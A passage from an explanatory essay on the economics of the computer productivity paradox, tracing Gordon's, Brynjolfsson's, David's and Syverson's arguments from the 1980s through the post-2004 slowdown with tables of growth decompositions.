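Gordon's curve rises steeply at first and is nearly flat by the last stage. It is a conjecture, and it assumes for simplicity that people used computers only for word processing. He thought the same point would hold for several uses, but that is true only if new uses come too slowly, or are worth too little, to make up for the flattening of the old ones. He named spreadsheets as the other activity that the personal computer had revolutionized, and memory typewriters could not run them.

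Gordon had also been using word processors for years. He granted that the newest software was easier to learn, which could matter a lot to someone who had never managed to use the older version. But this benefit was uncertain. When Microsoft studied people using the version of Windows before Windows 95, nearly half avoided running more than one program at a time because it confused them. The average beginner took ten minutes to open a program that was not already visible. Microsoft's usability manager told Gibbs that adding less and less useful features had made it harder for people to find the ones they needed. Some of the extra computing power may therefore have slowed office work.

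Gordon used his own computers as an example. He paid $2,500 for his first one in 1983 and $1,000 for the one he was using in 2000. If quality-adjusted prices had fallen by 25 percent a year, the newer machine provided 28 times as much computing as the first, worth $70,100 at 1983 prices. He said his productivity had "hardly budged". If it had not changed at all, his output per unit of computing had fallen by about 96 percent.

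His output per dollar had gone up, however, because the new machine cost 60 percent less. At those prices, a machine as powerful as his old one would have cost only about $36 in 2000, so the other $964 went toward extra power, and he thought he got very little for it. But manufacturers did not sell $36 computers, and an old machine might not have run the programs he needed. Triplett contrasted this with the Model T Ford, which people could buy used and still drive on the same roads as a new one.

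Triplett agreed with Gordon that people computerize the most valuable tasks first. As a graduate student he had taken his punched cards to the computer center and waited, because computer time cost more than his own. By 1998 he had a computer on his desk that sat unused until he needed it. He did not consider this wasteful, since it makes sense to leave a cheap machine idle to save a person's time.

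The limit of human time matters much less when a computer can work unattended. Gordon acknowledged that robots and computer-controlled machine tools had raised productivity in manufacturing, and that faster computers had helped banks and insurers produce statements and policies. His argument therefore fits Landauer's distinction between automating work and helping people do it, which matters again for AI agents.

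### What the demand for computers shows

Gordon also looked for signs of diminishing returns in data on prices and purchases. For each of three periods, he compared how fast the price of computing power fell with how fast the quantity bought rose. If the demand curve did not shift, the ratio of the second rate to the first gives the price elasticity of demand. The last two columns show what each elasticity would mean if the price halved.

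| Period | Elasticity | Quantity bought | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1987 | 1.96 | 3.9 times as much | +95% |
| 1987–1995 | 1.19 | 2.3 times as much | +14% |
| 1995–1999 | 1.11 | 2.2 times as much | +8% |

Spending on computers grew rapidly as a share of the economy before 1987 and hardly at all after that. Gordon saw this as consistent with his view that people had developed the most important uses of computers more than a decade earlier.

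But the demand curve almost certainly did shift between 1972 and 1987, when the personal computer and the spreadsheet arrived. If the true elasticity was 1.19 throughout, halving the price would have made purchases 2.3 times as large, and new uses would have had to raise them by another 70 percent to reach 3.9 times. This explanation fits the data on prices and quantities alone as well as an elasticity of 1.96 does.

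After 1987, it seems that either buyers became less responsive to lower prices or new uses arrived more slowly. Both possibilities give Gordon some support, but they have different implications for the future, because a single important invention could end a shortage of new uses.

The decline in elasticity may also be smaller than it looks. Gordon pointed out in a footnote that official price indexes missed the savings from switching from mainframes to personal computers. Including those savings, he calculated that prices fell by 35 percent a year between 1972 and 1987, compared with 20 percent in the usual figures. The same growth in spending would imply an elasticity of only about 1.5. If the later figures need no similar correction, more than half of the drop between the first two periods disappears. Brynjolfsson's own estimate for 1970 to 1989 was even lower, at 1.33.

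### What large firms earned on computers

*Paradox Lost* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1996) found very high returns on computer spending, using 1,248 observations of 367 firms between 1988 and 1992. Gordon reports the estimate as a gross return of more than 50 percent a year on computers, compared with 15 to 20 percent on other investments. If the best uses of computers had been over by 1987, additional spending after that should have earned little.

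To estimate such returns, economists fit a production function, a formula that links a firm's output to what it uses. A common version is

output = *A* × computers^*a* × other capital^*b* × labor^*c*

Here *A* stands for the firm's general efficiency, and *a* is the percentage by which output rises when the firm has 1 percent more computers. The yearly gross return on one more dollar of computers is *a* × output ÷ computers. For example, if a firm produces $1 billion a year with $20 million of computers and *a* is 0.01, one more dollar of computers adds 50 cents to yearly output.

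Returns can therefore be high and still diminish. If this firm doubles its computers and changes nothing else, the next dollar it spends on them will bring in only about 25 cents. A tiny error in *a* also has a large effect on the estimated return. If the true value of *a* is 0.005, the return before doubling is 25 cents rather than 50.

According to Gibbs, Brynjolfsson had earlier analyzed 367 firms and found a return of 81 percent on computers. Roach complained that Brynjolfsson was crediting computers with success that had other causes. Brynjolfsson disputed this, but the concern is reasonable, since a well-managed firm may both produce more and buy more computers. If the returns were real, there are at least three ways to reconcile them with slow growth in the economy as a whole.

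#### High user cost

Computers may have needed a very high gross return just to break even, because they became obsolete so quickly. A personal computer could carry out about 0.33 million instructions per second in 1978 and 150 million in 1994, so one new PC had about as much computing power as 450 of the old ones. Roach guessed that 80 to 90 percent of US companies' hardware spending went to replacing obsolete equipment.

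A gross return of 50 percent is lower than the 68 percent that Oliner and Sichel calculated for personal computers, though the two figures cover different years and machines. Sanjeev Dewan used data similar to Brynjolfsson and Hitt's and also found high gross returns, but found little evidence that information technology performed significantly better than the equipment it replaced.

When employees waste time on their computers, the firm produces less, so a study that measures the firm's output already reflects much of Gartner's $13,000. Subtracting the full amount as well would count that part twice.

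#### Unmeasured complementary investment

Some of the return attributed to computers may come from other spending. Suppose a firm spends $100 on computers and $300 on training and reorganization, and together they bring in $60 a year. If the firm records only the computers as an investment, the computers seem to earn 60 percent. The return on the full $400 is 15 percent, about what other investments earned.

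Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* supports this explanation with case studies and statistical evidence from firms. It concludes that organizational investments strongly affect the value of computers, and that many of the benefits are intangible and hard to measure. Brynjolfsson told Gibbs that productivity might grow faster as companies reorganized, which is consistent with David's delay hypothesis. Buying more machines often disappointed, partly because a firm that adds computers without changing how people work will reach diminishing returns sooner than one that does both.

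#### Taking business from other firms

Gordon thought firms with many computers might have gained at the expense of firms with fewer. If a store uses its computers to win customers from a competitor, its output rises even though the two stores together sell no more than before. The competitor may then have to buy computers to keep the customers it has left. Triplett gives the example of stock trading, where better information can affect who makes money without increasing the total.

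If this were the main explanation, gains to individual firms should largely cancel out across an industry. Kevin Stiroh's study of 35 industries, which both Gordon and Triplett cite, offers some support. In the industries that used computers most, total factor productivity growth fell on average as the stock of computers grew. But Stiroh also found that heavier use of computers raised an industry's labor productivity, because firms substituted cheap computing for labor and other inputs. Firms can't produce that gain just by taking customers from one another.

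Hitt and Brynjolfsson did not find higher profits, which also makes it doubtful that the returns came mainly from taking rivals' customers, since firms that did so might be expected to earn more. Gordon could reply that competition from those rivals eliminated the extra profits. He had no direct estimate of how much business moved between firms, and he acknowledged that the conflict between the firm-level and national evidence was unresolved.

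High user costs probably explain more of the gap, since every firm that bought computers had to cover those costs. Complementary investment could explain why some firms did much better than others with similar machines. Under either explanation, the computers could still have been useful. They were such a small part of the capital stock that even a very good return on them would have been hard to see in the national figures.

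## The internet and telecom boom, 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth picked up at the end of 1995. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 1.47 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.51 percent a year over the next five years, according to *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007). Gordon wrote in *Hi-tech Innovation and Productivity Growth* (2002) that economists had "without exception" failed to forecast the pickup, just as they had failed to foresee the slowdown of the 1970s.

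### The investment surge

Computer prices had started falling much faster. By Gordon's figures, quality-adjusted hardware prices fell by about 15 percent a year from 1987 to 1995 and by 31 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Web browsers also gave people a new reason to own a computer, and by the end of 2000 about half of American households were online. Investment in computer hardware, measured by the computing power it bought, grew by more than 30 percent a year for five years in a row.

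The computer boom was much smaller when measured in dollars. Hardware stayed at around 1.3 percent of private business output through the late 1990s, so buyers were mostly getting far more computing for the same share of their money.

Gordon thought several temporary conditions had inflated demand. Technology companies could raise money cheaply on the stock market. Inflation stayed low, partly because imports and computers were getting cheaper, so the Federal Reserve kept interest rates between 4.5 and 6.5 percent even while the economy was running above its normal capacity. Low rates encouraged more investment and pushed share prices up further. Many companies also replaced old machines early because they feared that programs storing the year as two digits would fail in 2000. Other buyers were internet start-ups that soon went bankrupt.

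### David's comparison with electric motors

The revival seemed to confirm a prediction Paul David had made several years earlier. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he urged economists to judge the information revolution over a long enough period, using the electrification of factories as a guide. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

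Even factories that had motors often gained little from them at first. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This change often made sense only once the old factory was due for replacement.

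If computers were similar, a company that computerized its old paper procedures would gain little until it changed them. Gordon rejected the comparison because computers had worked well from the start. In the published version of his paper, quoted in Wilson Quarterly's *Is the New Economy History?*, he concluded that "the main productivity gains of computers have already been achieved".

A revival in the national productivity figures could not settle this disagreement by itself. If David was right, companies that used computers should have become more productive as they learned to work differently. But the national figures could also have improved just because computer manufacturers were getting better at making computers.

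### Gordon's decomposition of the revival

Gordon therefore tried to work out where the extra growth came from. Labor productivity grew 2.82 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, 1.35 percentage points faster than from 1972 to 1995. He divided the difference as follows.

| Source of the acceleration | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Temporary effect of the business cycle | 0.54 |
| Changes in price measurement and labor quality | 0.19 |
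| More computer capital per hour worked | 0.33 |
| Faster total factor productivity growth in making computers and their chips | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.35 |

The cyclical part arises because companies whose sales rise quickly get more work out of their existing staff before hiring more, which raises output per hour for a while. Gordon estimated that hours worked change by about three quarters as much as output does. He thought output was growing too fast to last, because unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.2 percent and could not keep falling.

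After these subtractions, he found no acceleration in total factor productivity outside the manufacture of computers and chips. He then removed all manufacturing of durable goods, such as machinery and cars, which was about 12 percent of the private business economy. In the other 88 percent, trend growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 percentage points after adjusting for measurement and labor quality. The extra computers alone should have raised it by more than that, so he concluded that trend growth in total factor productivity had slowed. Since most computers were in service industries, he thought Solow's paradox still held there.

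The weak point is the cyclical adjustment, which attributes 40 percent of the revival to the business cycle from four years of data. Gordon tested this by assuming that more of the fall in unemployment could last. That moved only 0.11 percentage points from the cycle to the trend, too little to change his main result. A better test was to wait for a recession and see whether the gains disappeared.

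### Why the internet seemed to add so little

Gordon attributed the internet's small effect partly to people's limited time, since hours spent online mostly replaced hours spent on television, books or games. He accepted that consumers valued the internet but thought it added much less to living standards than electric light or indoor plumbing had.

Some business spending on the web defended sales that companies already had. Barnes & Noble and Borders would have been content to sell books in shops, but competition from Amazon forced them to build websites. Other spending duplicated what companies were already doing. Mail-order firms that opened online stores still printed and mailed their catalogs, and workers still had to pack and deliver each order. Much of the information on the web, such as airline timetables, had already been available in less convenient forms.

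Office workers also used fast connections at work for personal purposes. One online games store received 65 percent of its orders on weekdays between nine and five.

These examples convincingly describe the web in 2000, but most concern how companies were using it at the time. A retailer that runs both a catalog and a website has higher costs for a few years, but may later print fewer catalogs. The factory owners David described did something similar when they kept their shafts and belts.

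Gordon also argued that the web had not made buyers want more computing at a given price, because purchases did not rise any faster relative to the fall in prices after 1995 than before. But this argument assumes that without the web, buyers would have kept responding to price cuts as strongly as they had before. Gordon's own theory implies that their response would have weakened as they ran out of valuable uses. If that is right, the steady response to much faster price cuts suggests that something was adding to demand. In 2002 Gordon wrote that the web had helped to spur "an explosion in demand", although he repeated the older argument later in the same paper.

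### Retail, wholesale and finance

In *Productivity Growth and the New Economy* (2002), William Nordhaus of Yale challenged the claim that the productivity revival was confined to a small part of manufacturing. He removed machinery, electrical equipment, telephone services and software from the figures. Labor productivity growth in the rest of nonfarm business still rose by 1.32 percentage points between 1977–89 and 1995–2000, compared with 1.61 points when those industries are included.

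The industries that contributed most to the acceleration were big users of computers.

| Industry | Growth in output per hour, 1977–89 | Growth in output per hour, 1995–2000 | Contribution to the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 1.3% a year | 5.3% a year | 0.46 points |
| Securities and commodity brokers | 2.8% a year | 18.2% a year | 0.32 points |
| Wholesale trade | 2.8% a year | 5.9% a year | 0.27 points |

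Together they supplied about two thirds of the total. The figure for brokers is somewhat suspect, because there was a stock market bubble in these years and Nordhaus counted finance among the industries whose output is poorly measured. When he excluded the poorly measured industries and the four technology industries, growth still rose by about three quarters of a percentage point.

Gordon argued in a published comment on Nordhaus that 1.61 points was far too high a starting figure. Nordhaus had measured output by adding up incomes, which grew faster than spending in those years although the two should match, and had stopped at the peak of the boom. Using spending instead, including 2001, and making two smaller corrections cut the acceleration to 0.84 points. This is a fair criticism of Nordhaus's estimate of the revival's size, but it does not show that the gains were concentrated in computer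 manufacturing. By December 2002 Gordon was reporting that productivity growth outside manufacturing had risen by about a point after 1995, before any adjustment for the business cycle.

It was harder to establish whether computers caused the acceleration. Nordhaus counted only what the technology industries produced. In another comment on the paper, Daniel Sichel added the effect of computers on the businesses that bought them, and found that information technology accounted for nearly two thirds of the acceleration. His calculation makes the usual growth accounting assumption that computers earned the same return as other investments, and also assumes that they did so as soon as they were installed.

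Gordon cited a study of individual stores that makes both assumptions look doubtful for retail. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores replacing less productive ones. The average store that stayed in business had no productivity growth, although retailers were investing heavily in computers and even small shops had long scanned bar codes. The new stores included the "big boxes" of chains such as Wal-Mart and Home Depot.

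European companies bought the same hardware and software, but productivity growth in Europe did not revive. Another study that Gordon cited found that the gap in productivity growth between the United States and Europe in the late 1990s came entirely from retail, wholesale and securities trading, and more than half of it came from retail. Gordon blamed European rules on land use, opening hours and hiring, which made it hard to build large stores outside towns.

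A 2001 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, had reached a related conclusion, tracing nearly all of the acceleration to six sectors, including retail, wholesale, securities, and computer and chip manufacturing. In retail, it attributed much of the acceleration to Wal-Mart, whose methods competitors had to copy. Oliner and colleagues list the study among those that emphasize information technology less than their own work does.

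Gordon took the retail evidence to mean that computers played only a minor role, "perhaps necessary but not sufficient". But the evidence is also very close to what David had described, since computers raised productivity only when companies built new kinds of stores around them. Wal-Mart could hardly have managed its deliveries and stock as it did without computers, while a small shop with the same bar-code scanner had no comparable network of warehouses to connect it to.

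### The telecom and dot-com bust

The investment boom ended in 2000. Computer prices kept falling by about 20 percent a year, but buyers hardly responded. Gordon calculated that the ratio of growth in purchases to the fall in prices dropped from about 1.2 in the late 1990s to 0.28 between 2000 and 2002. At those rates, dollar spending on computers would have fallen by about a quarter in two years. The ratio is a poor guide to price elasticity in a recession, when companies postpone purchases they would normally make, but computer manufacturers did lose revenue.

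Telecommunications companies were in much worse trouble. Until 1995 a fiber-optic line could carry only one color of light. Engineers then found a way to send many colors at once, which multiplied a line's capacity by as much as 300. By Gordon's account, the number of one-page emails that a single strand could carry at a time rose from 25,000 in 1995 to 25 million in 2002. Meanwhile, companies were laying new cable across the country. Since digging the trench was a large part of the cost, they had good reason to put in more strands than they needed.

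According to Gordon, 97 percent of fiber capacity was unused in 2002. The rent on a data line between cities had been falling by 67 percent a year, enough to reduce it to about a ninth in two years.

Use can be this low even when demand grows very fast. A strand that was full in 1995 would be only 3 percent full in 2002 if its capacity rose a thousandfold and its traffic rose thirtyfold. The builders were right that people would send much more data, but they badly underestimated how much the existing lines would soon be able to carry and how many competitors were building for the same customers.

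Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest long-distance telephone companies, followed in July after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost to build, and the cables stayed in service.

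If 3 percent of a network is in use, traffic has to double about five times to fill it. That takes five years if traffic doubles every year and ten years if it grows by 41 percent a year. Companies brought idle strands into use route by route, and engineers kept increasing what each strand could carry, so there was no clear date when the spare capacity ran out.

Internet retailers had a different problem. Many had customers but lost money serving them. In 1999, according to figures Gordon reported, Amazon lost 44 cents for every dollar of sales, the toy seller eToys lost $1.10 and drugstore.com lost $3.32. Gordon wrote that the web benefited consumers greatly, but that most of these companies had not found a way to earn money from what they gave away.

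Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value between the end of 1999 and the fall of 2001, but its customers spent more. Its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $6.9 billion in 2004, and it made its first annual profit in 2003.

Other companies took longer to make money from what they offered. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that Google and Facebook eventually did so through advertising, and that Microsoft continued to prosper from software fees. Facebook was not founded until 2004, so its success did not help people who had bought internet shares in 1999.

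### Productivity after the crash

Productivity growth sped up as investment in information technology slowed, although many analysts had expected both to slow. In *Exploding Productivity Growth*, Gordon (2003) put productivity growth at 2.56 percent a year from the end of 1995 to mid-2000 and 3.46 percent a year over the following three years.

Oliner and colleagues later divided the growth among its sources. This table shows the main components in percentage points a year. It leaves out small adjustments for how intensively companies used their equipment and for the disruption of installing it.

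| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital per hour | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Total factor productivity in producing information technology | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Labor quality | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Growth in labor productivity | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

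The table fits Gordon's original argument fairly well for the late 1990s. Producing and buying more information technology accounted for the whole acceleration, while total factor productivity in the rest of the economy contributed only 0.2 points more than before. After 2000, the contribution of information technology fell by 0.7 points, and the rest of the economy more than made up for it.

#### Delayed benefits

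The timing fits David's hypothesis well. Companies bought computers in the late 1990s, spent several years reorganizing, and became more productive just as they began buying fewer. The productivity J-curve is another reason to expect this pattern, because national accounts mostly leave out spending on reorganization.

By one estimate that Oliner and colleagues cite, American businesses spent about $1 trillion a year from 2000 to 2003 on intangible assets that the national accounts left out, such as new procedures, brands and some research. That was nearly as much as all the business investment the accounts included.

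Oliner and colleagues had no direct yearly figures up to 2006, so they inferred the growth of this hidden capital from the growth of information technology:

growth of intangible capital = growth of IT capital + 1.25 × (growth in the user cost of IT − growth in the user cost of intangible capital)

The idea is that companies need both computers and the intangible capital they build by reorganizing, but use relatively more computers as computers get cheaper. For example, if each year IT capital grows by 15 percent and its user cost falls by 10 percent, while the cost of reorganizing stays the same, intangible capital grows by 2.5 percent.

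With this correction, productivity growth looks higher in the late 1990s and lower after 2000, as the J-curve predicts. This evidence is limited because the formula assumes that companies reorganize in step with their computer purchases, so it can't show whether they did.

#### Cost cutting

Gordon had another explanation for the gain in output per hour, which was that companies cut staff to restore their profits. The profits that large companies reported grew by 70 percent between early 1998 and early 2000, partly through accounting tricks, and then fell by more than half within a year. Many executives had stock options, so they badly needed to raise profits again. From mid-2000 to mid-2003 the economy grew by only 1.5 percent a year, and much of the gain in output per hour came from companies using fewer hours of work.

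Productivity usually jumps at the start of a recovery. Across seven recoveries since 1958, Gordon found that it grew 2.7 points faster than its trend in the first year and slightly slower than trend over the next two. The jump after the 2001 recession was about average in size, but the usual causes in his equation left about 2 points unexplained, compared with 0.3 on average.

Oliner and colleagues found support for the cost-cutting explanation in industry data. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterward. Industries' investment in information technology was linked to their productivity gains in the 1990s but not after 2000. This is some evidence against the delay hypothesis, because delayed gains should have been largest in the industries that invested most in the 1990s.

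The two explanations may overlap. A company might install a system that does the work of ten clerks but keep the clerks until it has to lay them off in a bad year. The saving would look like cost cutting, although the system made it possible. Cost cutting seems to better explain the sudden jump in 2002 and 2003, while delayed benefits could help explain why growth stayed fairly strong for several years.

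In 2000 Gordon dismissed the idea of a delayed payoff, but by the end of 2003 he considered delayed benefits from intangible capital one of the two most compelling explanations of the surge. He was also wrong that the main productivity gains from computers were over. From 1995 to 2006, productivity grew faster on average than it had before 1995, and producing and using information technology accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

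Still, the episode only partly vindicates David, because his comparison gave no date for the payoff and no indication of how long it would last. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues noted that productivity growth had already slowed considerably. They expected growth of about 2.25 percent a year from then on, with a range of 1.25 to 3.25 percent. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected around 2.5 percent a year for the next decade.

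### Carr's "IT Doesn't Matter"

In May 2003, while technology companies were still recovering from the crash, the writer Nicholas Carr published "IT Doesn't Matter" in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared information technology with railroads and electric power. Factories that adopted electricity early had an advantage over their rivals, but they lost it once every factory had electricity. Carr thought computers had reached this point. He argued that they were already more powerful than most businesses needed, that anyone could afford them, and that the unused fiber showed internet capacity had caught up with demand. He advised companies to spend less, let others try new technology first, and worry more about failures and security than about new opportunities.

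His argument about competitive advantage was sound but incomplete. Hitt and Brynjolfsson had found in the early 1990s that computers raised productivity without raising profits, for much the same reason. But a company can't stop buying something just because its rivals have it too, as a bank would lose its customers without electric light even though having it brings no advantage.

Carr also cited a study by the consulting firm Alinean, in which the 25 companies with the best financial returns spent 0.8 percent of their revenue on information technology, compared with 3.7 percent for a typical company. The difference does not show that spending less makes a company more profitable, because some kinds of business need far less computing per dollar of sales than others, and fast-growing sales lower the ratio even if a company spends heavily.

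John Seely Brown and John Hagel replied in the same magazine that companies gained an advantage from the new ways of working that technology made possible, rather than from the technology itself. The evidence from retailing supports them, since few stores could build a chain like Wal-Mart even though nearly all of them could buy a scanner.

The claim that business already had more computing than it needed was a forecast about demand, and Gordon had made a similar one a few months earlier. He pointed out that if chips kept improving at the pace of the late 1990s, computers would be about a thousand times as powerful by 2012. He doubted that people would find enough uses for that power, partly because software was improving much more slowly than hardware. He expected information technology's share of the economy's spending to decline, and thought that five more years of 30 percent growth in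 computer investment were unlikely. DeLong (2003), in *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, thought instead that demand was elastic enough for spending on information technology to take a growing share of the economy as prices fell.

Gordon's forecast about hardware proved much more accurate than Carr's broader claim. In the years right after the crash, companies did not return to buying computers as they had in 1999. But information technology capital per hour added 0.61 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2000 to 2006, more than it had before 1995. In the US national accounts, hardware's contribution to economic growth was very small by the early 2020s, while software's had risen well above its earlier average, because businesses still had uses for computing but were putting more of their money into software.

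Carr also predicted, more accurately, that suppliers would sell computing as a utility, much as power companies sell electricity. He expected this to make computing cheap and unremarkable. It also let new companies rent as much computing as they needed without first buying the machines.

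## Smartphones, cloud services and slow growth after 2004

Carr's prediction that companies would rent their computing soon came true. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and processing power over the internet, a business now called cloud computing, and in 2007 Apple released the iPhone. By the mid-2010s most American adults carried a smartphone. Yet productivity growth had fallen by more than half. *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (Syverson, 2016) reports that output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015.

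The slow growth after 2004 supports the diminishing returns argument more strongly than any other episode. In 1987 an optimist could reply to Solow that computers were still a tiny part of the capital stock and that firms had barely begun to adapt to them, but both replies were much weaker by 2015.

### When and where growth slowed

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that the 2008 financial crisis came too late to have caused the slowdown. His paper *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2014) found that growth in both labor productivity and total factor productivity had slowed before the recession began. He also considered whether a bubble in housing and finance had inflated the earlier figures, and concluded from data for individual industries and states that it had not. The slowdown was in industries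 that produced information technology or used it heavily.

DeLong (2014) read the same calculations differently, as a sign that the recession did lasting damage. Fernald estimated that potential output, meaning what the economy can produce at normal capacity, grew by 3.2 percent a year from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007, but by only 1.45 percent a year after that. Potential output also depends on how many people are available to work, however, so it is a less direct guide to productivity than output per hour.

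Syverson found productivity slowdowns of similar size in 28 of 29 other countries, and 24 of the 29 still showed a slowdown when he left out 2008 and 2009. This is evidence against attributing the whole slowdown to computers. European productivity growth had not revived in the late 1990s, so the end of a computer boom is unlikely to explain why it fell afterward.

In *De-industrialization and the Great Productivity Slowdown*, Fisher (2025) argues that productivity growth declined over a much longer period, without a sudden break, largely because of the shift away from manufacturing. In the United States, manufacturing's share of the economy fell from 30 to 10 percent after the 1950s, according to Gordon (2013) in *U.S. Productivity Growth*. Such a shift could slow growth gradually, but Gordon and Ryu (2026) find that output per hour within manufacturing also fell, by 0.3 percent a year over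 the 13 years after 2010.

### Gordon's claim that the reorganization was over

After the slowdown, Gordon returned to a version of his original argument. He now accepted that computers had transformed business methods, but in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* he called the recovery of 1995 to 2004 temporary. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the transformation was largely complete by about 2005. Offices had replaced typewriters, filing cabinets and paper catalogs with networked computers, and shops had bar-code scanners and machines that approved card payments in seconds. He thought offices and shops still worked in much the same way ten years later.

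A change of this kind speeds up growth only while it is happening. Suppose reorganizing raises firms' output per hour by 15 percent over ten years. Productivity growth is then about 1.4 percentage points higher each year during that time. Afterward it returns to its old rate, although firms keep the 15 percent gain. Gordon's account therefore explains how growth could fall sharply without computers becoming any less useful.

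The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes a choice Gordon also gave audiences to try to show that newer inventions mattered less. They could keep everything invented before 2002, including Windows 98 laptops, Amazon and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since then, including the iPhone and Facebook, but give up running water. Audiences laughed because the choice was obvious. Their reaction shows that people value plumbing more than a phone, but the choice compares ten years of inventions with everything before them. It is also little evidence of what businesses could do with the newer ones.

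His claim about shops has held up poorly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that online sales were only 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and took about two decades to approach 10 percent. Retailers first had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to change their habits. Syverson (2026) finds that retail productivity grew substantially faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Shops evidently still had much digital reorganization to do in 2005, even if it did not cause all of this later gain.

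### Faster chips and weaker growth

In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) agreed with Gordon that computers were adding much less to growth than before. The table gives their main estimates, in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital per hour | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Total factor productivity in producing information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
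| Total factor productivity in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Growth in labor productivity | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Information technology still contributed 0.64 percentage points to labor productivity growth after 2004, more than a third of the total. But its contribution had fallen by more than half, and total factor productivity in the rest of the economy had almost stopped growing.

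Part of the decline reflected where electronics were made, not how useful computers were. American companies moved much of their electronics manufacturing abroad, and by 2012 the share of output from computer hardware, communication equipment and chips had fallen more than 70 percent from its 2000 peak. When a factory moves to Asia, its efficiency gains no longer count toward American productivity, even if American offices use what it makes.

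Byrne and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the revolution was not over, mainly because chips were still improving quickly. Engineers measure this progress by how long it takes to shrink the width of a chip's smallest feature by 30 percent, which roughly halves the feature's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). This took three years on average until 1993 and about two years from then until 2012.

However, smaller features no longer gave buyers as much extra speed. Running chips faster produced more heat, so in 2006 Intel began to rely less on raising chip speed and more on putting several processors on each chip. Byrne and colleagues estimate that performance on standard tests improved by about 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, which was fast but slower than in the 1990s.

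Official statistics showed processor prices falling by about 50 percent a year until 2007 and hardly at all in 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected that these figures were misleading, because Intel had often stopped cutting the list price of an old chip when a better one came out. Customers were probably getting discounts that the list did not show. Using only each chip's launch price, they found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011.

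This is good evidence that computing kept getting cheaper, but it is a weak reply to Gordon. He argued that people were running out of uses for better chips. Chips got much better in this period while productivity barely grew, as he would expect.

In their main projection, Byrne and colleagues expected labor productivity to grow by 1.8 percent a year. In a better case, information technology improved faster and productivity grew by about 2.5 percent a year. Much of the difference came from assuming that faster improvement in information technology would also make the rest of the economy more innovative, which was the point in dispute.

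#### The cost of keeping up with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but at a rising cost. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this with a simple relation:

growth rate of chip density = research productivity × number of researchers

Transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years. The number of researchers is calculated by dividing research budgets by the wages of skilled workers, so it is really a measure of spending.

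Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on whether progress is measured in transistors added or in percentage improvement. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and by 2014 it added a billion or more, so each researcher was adding far more transistors. But each researcher contributed much less to the percentage improvement, which determines how fast computing gets cheaper. Chipmakers kept up the pace by spending more, which they could afford because the market for chips was growing. If customers had lost interest in better chips, progress would probably have slowed.

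### Syverson's comparison with electrification

Slow growth after a boom can be temporary. In *Will History Repeat Itself?*, Syverson (2013) compared productivity in the computer era and during electrification. He found that the electrification era had a similar slowdown, followed by a new acceleration. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later updated the comparison, which also covers the internal combustion engine.

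| | Electricity and engines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | about 1890–1915 | about 1970–95 |
| Fast growth | 1915–24 | 1995–2004 |
| Slow growth again | 1924–32 | after 2004 |
| Fast growth again | 1933–40, at 2.7 percent a year | |

David used electrification to explain why the benefits of computers came late. Syverson added to this argument that the benefits may come more than once, as people find new uses for a technology after the obvious ones.

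The resemblance is striking but rests on one earlier case. The second slowdown in that case ended in the worst years of the Great Depression, and the growth that followed was partly a recovery from the Depression. The timing has not matched closely either. The comparison lines up 1915 with 1995, so the second acceleration should have started around 2013. But labor productivity grew only 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017, according to *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025).

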